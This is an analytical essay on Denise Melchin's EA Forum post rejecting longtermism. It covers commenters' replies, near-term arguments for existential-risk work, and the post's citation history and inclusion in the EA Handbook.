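MacAskill's essay describes a more concrete mechanism, in which a dominant government trains an AI to understand and enforce a constitution and stores copies of the AI in several places. The government could periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Such a regime would avoid the problem past rulers faced of dying and leaving power to successors who wanted other things. MacAskill is not confident that this will happen, but he thinks such events are likely enough within the lifetimes of people alive today to make work on them worthwhile. His argument bears directly on how likely bad lock-ins are, which Melchin had said she would investigate.

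Readers also questioned her fallback, which was neartermist work. One asked whether she should be a "medium-termist", arguing that even a fairly short future probably lasts more than a few hundred years, so tackling climate change might be better than giving out bednets. Her post doesn't rule this out, since she thought people could do good that lasts about a century, long enough for much of the benefit of cutting emissions.

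Two commenters suggested preparing for lock-ins that may come later by investing money or recruiting more people to the movement. The opening commenter added that uncertainty is a reason for research. If a large asteroid were approaching and nobody was sure how to stop it, the commenter argued, people should put huge resources into finding out rather than donate to the Against Malaria Foundation.

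Her pessimism provides a partial answer. Thorstad points out that saving for the future is less worthwhile when existential risk is high, because there may be nobody left to benefit. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study, reaches the related conclusion that people can partly offset the risk of their own death by having children, but that the risk of human extinction always makes them more impatient. This argument is stronger against saving for centuries than against keeping a reserve for the next thirty years, or against research.

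Melchin corrected the summary but otherwise gave no visible answer on AI alignment, medium-term work or saving for later. She also gave no visible answer to a commenter who asked how likely she thought extinction was each year and whether she expected every space colony to be wiped out too.

### Existential risk as a danger to people alive now

Melchin was one of the few people in the thread who argued for reducing existential risk simply because a catastrophe would kill people who are alive today. Her post had allowed for this argument, and on 21 April 2022 she added a comment with links on the subject. Two of them argued for existential-risk work on empirical rather than philosophical grounds, a change of focus that she "could not be more supportive of". She also linked to a post by Shulman on how the world could permanently solve the problem of catastrophic pandemics, the kind of argument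 about existential security she had asked for.

One of the two was an interview released a month after her post, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). Shulman argued that the risk of a disaster killing billions of people is alarmingly high and that governments could reduce it at a reasonable cost. US agencies already spend up to $4 million to save one life. At that rate, according to the episode's summary, the death of every American would be a $1,300 trillion disaster, so lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1.3 trillion, even without counting future generations. Shulman's examples included the successful US programme to track asteroids, although he expected an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs only about once every 100 million years.

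The other was a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He thought that if AI might kill people alive today and everyone they know, it was odd to persuade them to worry about it by discussing their descendants in the year 30,000. He cited a forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. In his view, longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" rarely disagree about what to do.

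Alexander tested this with a calculation. If seven billion people are alive, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction saves 7,000 lives on average. Charities like those GiveWell recommends could save as many lives for about $30 million. He doubted that the two approaches would conflict, because $30 million spent on existential risk should buy much more than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction.

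Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures do not support this. They assume that $1 billion of AI safety work has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, $30 million saves 2,100 present lives on average, and bednets do more than three times as much good for the same money. They also assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. If the chance is 1% and the money prevents the same share of catastrophes, the figure rises to 21,000 lives, and AI safety does much better than bednets. The near-term case therefore depends on the risk being fairly high, and Melchin thought extinction risks were high and rising. As Thorstad acknowledges, his model does little to weaken this case, because the case does not depend on what happens in later centuries.

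In a long reply to Alexander, MacAskill agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years, but he thought the agreement between longtermists and others was fragile. Someone who cares only about people alive now might decide to speed AI up if they think the risk is small compared with the chance of living forever. They might also overlook the danger that people succeed in aligning AI and then use it to lock in poor values. One commenter answered that anyone who is going to work on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI anyway, and that longtermism adds little once they do.

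MacAskill's warning applies less to Melchin than to the people he had in mind, because she wants to hand over the world in a good state. A permanent regime built on bad values would concern her even if everyone alive today benefited from it.

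## How the post was used and cited after 2021

By January 2026 Melchin's post had 257 points and 49 comments, according to EA Forum's *Criticism of longtermism and existential risk studies*, a reference page that lists about a hundred posts. Only one of the others, Nuño Sempere's account of why he is sceptical about existential risk from AI, had a higher score, and four had more comments.

| Post | Date | Points | Comments | Reading time |
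|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere on AI risk | January 2023 | 436 | 116 | 14 minutes |
| *Why I am probably not a longtermist* | September 2021 | 257 | 49 | 8 minutes |
| *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* | December 2021 | 249 | 31 | 28 minutes |
| *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad* | September 2022 | 225 | 27 | 7 minutes |
| *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* | August 2022 | 177 | 67 | 20 minutes |
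| *EA is more than longtermism* | May 2022 | 160 | 99 | 5 minutes |

Melchin's post earned about five points for every comment, while *EA is more than longtermism* earned fewer than two, so readers were more inclined to vote for her post than to argue with it. The score doesn't measure how many readers agreed with her, because experienced users' votes count for more and people also upvote posts they disagree with but are glad to have read. The long reply to critics of longtermism in the third row scored almost as high as her post.

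The same page lists Melchin's post as one of only three items under "Further reading". The other two are Brian Tomasik's 2015 essay on whether altruists should focus on short-term or far-future suffering, and Duncan Webb's 2021 post on formalising the washing-out hypothesis. Melchin's is the only one whose title rejects longtermism. The page's last edit is dated June 2022, a month after Forum members discussed whether to include her post in the movement's introductory course.

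### Choosing a critique for beginners

That discussion took place under *EA is more than longtermism*, which the user frances_lorenz posted on 3 May 2022. One commenter complained that the movement's main people, organisations and materials gave the impression that "you can have any view you want, so long as it's longtermism". They gave the example of the eight-week introductory fellowship, the main way in for students. Three of its five sections on causes were about longtermism, and the commenter could find no critique of it, even in the week on what the movement might be missing. About a year earlier, they had raised this with Aaron Gertler, who told them people who weren't longtermists had had little or no input. He invited suggestions, but the commenter never sent any, largely because they doubted anyone would use them.

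Another comment identifies the person who replied as Max Dalton, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Dalton agreed that the course needed some critiques, said an update was under way, and asked which critiques were best. He suggested three: Melchin's post, a post arguing that reducing extinction risk may not be good on balance, and something on infinite ethics (how to compare outcomes if the universe may contain infinite value).

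A critic whom another reader addressed as Michael called these good but "somewhat tentative and limited in scope". He could not think of any critique that was strong, readable, explicit and written in good faith, and he described three that somebody ought to write up properly:

- A defence of person-affecting views. He thought that the assumptions behind them were surprisingly hard to reject, but that some of the papers defending them were too old to answer later objections.
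- An argument from cluelessness. Webb had suggested that the further off an effect is, the less expected value we should give it. Michael also cited Berger's doubts about longtermist work.
- The worry, associated with Torres, that longtermism could lead to totalitarianism. Michael didn't take this very seriously himself, but he wanted longtermists to explain why they didn't believe it.

Michael was discussing a grant from Forethought to write some of this, and hoped to produce two or three articles within 18 months.

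Another commenter thought Melchin's post was the best of Dalton's candidates "by a very wide margin", because the other two were far too technical for beginners. The one on extinction risk takes 32 minutes to read, four times as long as hers. The commenter also said it wasn't a critique of longtermism, because its author wanted longtermists to work on s-risks and on changing the course of the future rather than on extinction risk. Someone answered that a person who rejects longtermism could still use the argument as part of a case that no longtermist project is clearly good. Another suggestion was Thorstad's paper *The Scope of Longtermism*, which argues that options good enough for the far future to outweigh everything else are rare.

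Michael was judging how strong the arguments were, and the commenter who preferred Melchin's post was judging whether a newcomer could follow them, so both could be right. "Tentative" is fair, as the "probably" in Melchin's title suggests. "Limited in scope" fits her post less well, because it touches on all three of Michael's subjects, though it gives each only a few lines.

One reader thought the original complaint sounded like a political rally and would put off longtermists who might otherwise have listened. This reader was also unsure that introductory material should have to include criticism, especially if opponents had campaigned for it. The commenter who had complained was "almost stunned" and replied that they had attacked the pressure to be a longtermist, not longtermism itself, and that a course on how to do the most good should presumably give arguments on both sides.

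### In the Handbook

Two months later, *What could the future hold?* (MaxDalton, 2022) introduced a chapter of the EA Handbook, a collection of readings for newcomers. In February 2026 the chapter's reading list still had three texts under "The case for and against longtermism": the first chapter of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, a post called *Why I find longtermism hard, and what keeps me motivated*, and Melchin's post. Judging by the titles, only Melchin's makes the case against.

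Dalton had put Melchin's post first among his candidates before anyone recommended it, so the discussion may only have confirmed his choice. His choice had a clearer effect on newcomers, who meet a critic unusually open to persuasion. She writes much more about her values than about whether anyone can calculate how present actions will affect the far future, which was Masrani's main complaint.

Melchin mentioned the Handbook herself in a January 2023 comment on *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*. That post had urged people to publish their criticisms of the movement even if it cost them funding, and said that they overestimated the danger. Melchin wrote that she used to think so too, and was ashamed of having put other people's fears down to social anxiety. Then in 2022 an explicitly longtermist organisation rejected her application straight away because she "wasn't bought into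 longtermism". By the time of her comment, the Handbook was using her post as "*the* critical piece on longtermism".

She had applied on a whim, thought the decision was fine and was glad to have been told the reason. But the experience convinced her that people who kept quiet for fear of losing opportunities had been more right than she had thought, especially if they depended on the movement for their income. She still believed that keeping quiet was harmful. This is only one case, and an organisation with a longtermist mission has an obvious reason to want staff who believe in it. However, many jobs in the movement were at such organisations, so even if each decision is fair, together they can leave people who share her views with far fewer jobs open to them.

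### Who linked to it

The stored copy of *Why I am probably not a longtermist* lists 16 links from elsewhere on the Forum, nine from posts and seven from comments. Three date from 2021, six from 2022, five from 2023, and one each from 2024 and 2025.

| Type of link | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletters and reading lists | 3 | Giving What We Can's September 2021 newsletter, *EA Updates for October 2021* and, judging by its title, *Food for Thought 15: Extinction* |
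| Critique for the course | 2 | Comments on *EA is more than longtermism* |
| Translations | 2 | Italian and Japanese |
| Melchin citing herself | 1 | Her comment about the job application |
| Probably a passing mention | 1 | A flowchart for choosing causes |
| Purpose unclear from the title | 7 | Among them a post on errors in GiveWell's analyses and one on harm reduction |

The newsletters appeared first, within eight days of the post's publication. The two comments about the course, which have 40 and 9 points, are probably Dalton's question and the reply expressing a preference for Melchin's post.

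People seem to have brought up Melchin's post at least as often in arguments about the movement as in arguments about longtermism. At least four of the seven comments are under posts about how the movement treats people who disagree. Three of them, the two on the course and Melchin's own, have already come up. The fourth, from December 2021, is under *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. Its author begins, "*Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*", and wanted the movement to fund critical work and protect whistle-blowers. Only one of the seven is clearly under a post about the case for longtermism. Someone linked to Melchin's post beneath *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* the day after Thorstad posted it, which makes sense because he had modelled the tension that gave her whiplash.

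Jack Malde's *A guided cause prioritisation flowchart*, from January 2022, is the highest-scoring of the 16, with 58 points. Malde tried to guide readers to a cause through a series of ethical and empirical questions. He noted that some people had "suggested/hinted" that pessimism about the future leads away from longtermism, which is probably where he linked to Melchin's post. He replied, as several commenters had to Melchin, that a pessimist can still work on making the future better. His flowchart therefore includes a route to "improving quality of the future" for pessimists, as well as for people who put suffering first or see no gain in adding happy people.

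Malde also included a question about whether humanity can become safe. He explained in a comment that if it can't, a catastrophe will come eventually, and people should work on the near term or perhaps the medium term. Melchin had reached a similar conclusion about existential security. Malde called the chart a first draft and apparently never finished it. In *July '25 EA Newsletter Poll* (2025), a reader, Mo Putera, said that the chart had helped him choose between causes, but that when he asked about updates, Malde replied that interest "seemed to be somewhat limited".

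EA Italy posted the Italian translation in January 2023, and the Japanese one followed in August. They drew almost no votes on the Forum, with one point for the Italian post and two for the Japanese. The Italian title begins with "[Opzionale]" ("optional"), which suggests it was extra reading for an Italian version of the course.

Links are a poor measure of how many people read the post. Students who read it for a course have no reason to link to it, and neither the Handbook chapter nor the "Further reading" list is among the 16.

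Uses outside the Forum are harder to find. One is the entry for *Why I am probably not a longtermist* in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography. Its AI-generated abstract attributes three claims to Melchin that she did not make: that she sees no value in creating happy people, is not concerned with far-future generations and believes that the future is bleak. It also leaves out her exception for lock-ins. Some human readers had made the first mistake too, when they took her to hold a person-affecting view.

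### Comments from later readers

The thread ends with several comments that are separate from the earlier exchanges. One commenter, who had not read the other comments, divided their remarks into "What was done well" and "What could be improved". They praised Melchin's willingness to challenge the movement's ideas, her arguments for being unsure whether the future will be good, and the sections on what would change her mind. They also thought she had pointed to a possibly neglected subject, preventing very bad outcomes.

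Most of the commenter's criticisms repeated earlier ones about s-risks and the length of the future, but their point about rough expected-value estimates was new. They accepted that such estimates could exaggerate the importance of the long term. A more careful method would combine each estimate with a prior belief about how much good projects tend to do. If a project was quickly estimated to do a million times as much good as bednets, someone who had been sure that no project could beat bednets by more than a hundred times would attribute the result to error, while someone who thought a few projects might be a million times better would discount it less. The commenter argued that the long term could still come out ahead unless the prior was "unreasonably narrow".

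This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses such estimates altogether, but Melchin doesn't dismiss them. Her poor record with them is a reason for her to start with a fairly narrow prior.

Another late commenter, who was "just noting my thoughts" and planned to come back, wanted to reduce suffering now and hand better values to future people. They thought longtermist and short-term work could overlap here. But they warned against "overfitting for present", meaning choosing what suits today's conditions at the expense of later ones. Their example was economic growth that helps the poorest now but raises greenhouse gas emissions.

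Both comments read like course exercises, but neither mentions a course. People were reading the Handbook online in those years. Two readers commented under Dalton's introduction, in August 2024 and July 2025, but they wrote about forecasting and funding applications and didn't mention Melchin.

### Why this post

The shortage of readable critiques and Melchin's plain language are the best-supported reasons for the post's place in the course. Dalton was looking for critiques, Michael said that good ones were scarce, and the commenter who preferred Melchin's said the others were difficult to read. Longtermism had plenty of critics by then. Masrani had collected his objections in *A Sequence Against Strong Longtermism* two months before Melchin posted, but the sequence had only 20 points in January 2026.

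There is less evidence that readers valued her stated cruxes. The late commenter specifically praised those sections, and several people in 2021 organised their replies around them. This shows that the cruxes made the post easier to answer, but doesn't explain the votes.

Melchin's standing in the movement probably helped as well, though nobody in the thread or in the discussion of the course gave it as a reason. Forum members knew her work. For example, *Summary and thoughts on Denise Melchin's post* responded to a different piece of hers and compared it with *My mistakes on the path to impact*. A Forum post that shared Torres's hostile article in August 2021 had only 6 points by January 2026, but Torres differed from Melchin in tone as well as standing, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more.

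None of this fully explains why the post stayed in the Handbook. *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad*, which appeared in September 2022, takes a minute less to read and scored nearly as well, so by then the editors had at least one other short, popular critique to choose from. They may have preferred Melchin's or seen no need to replace it.
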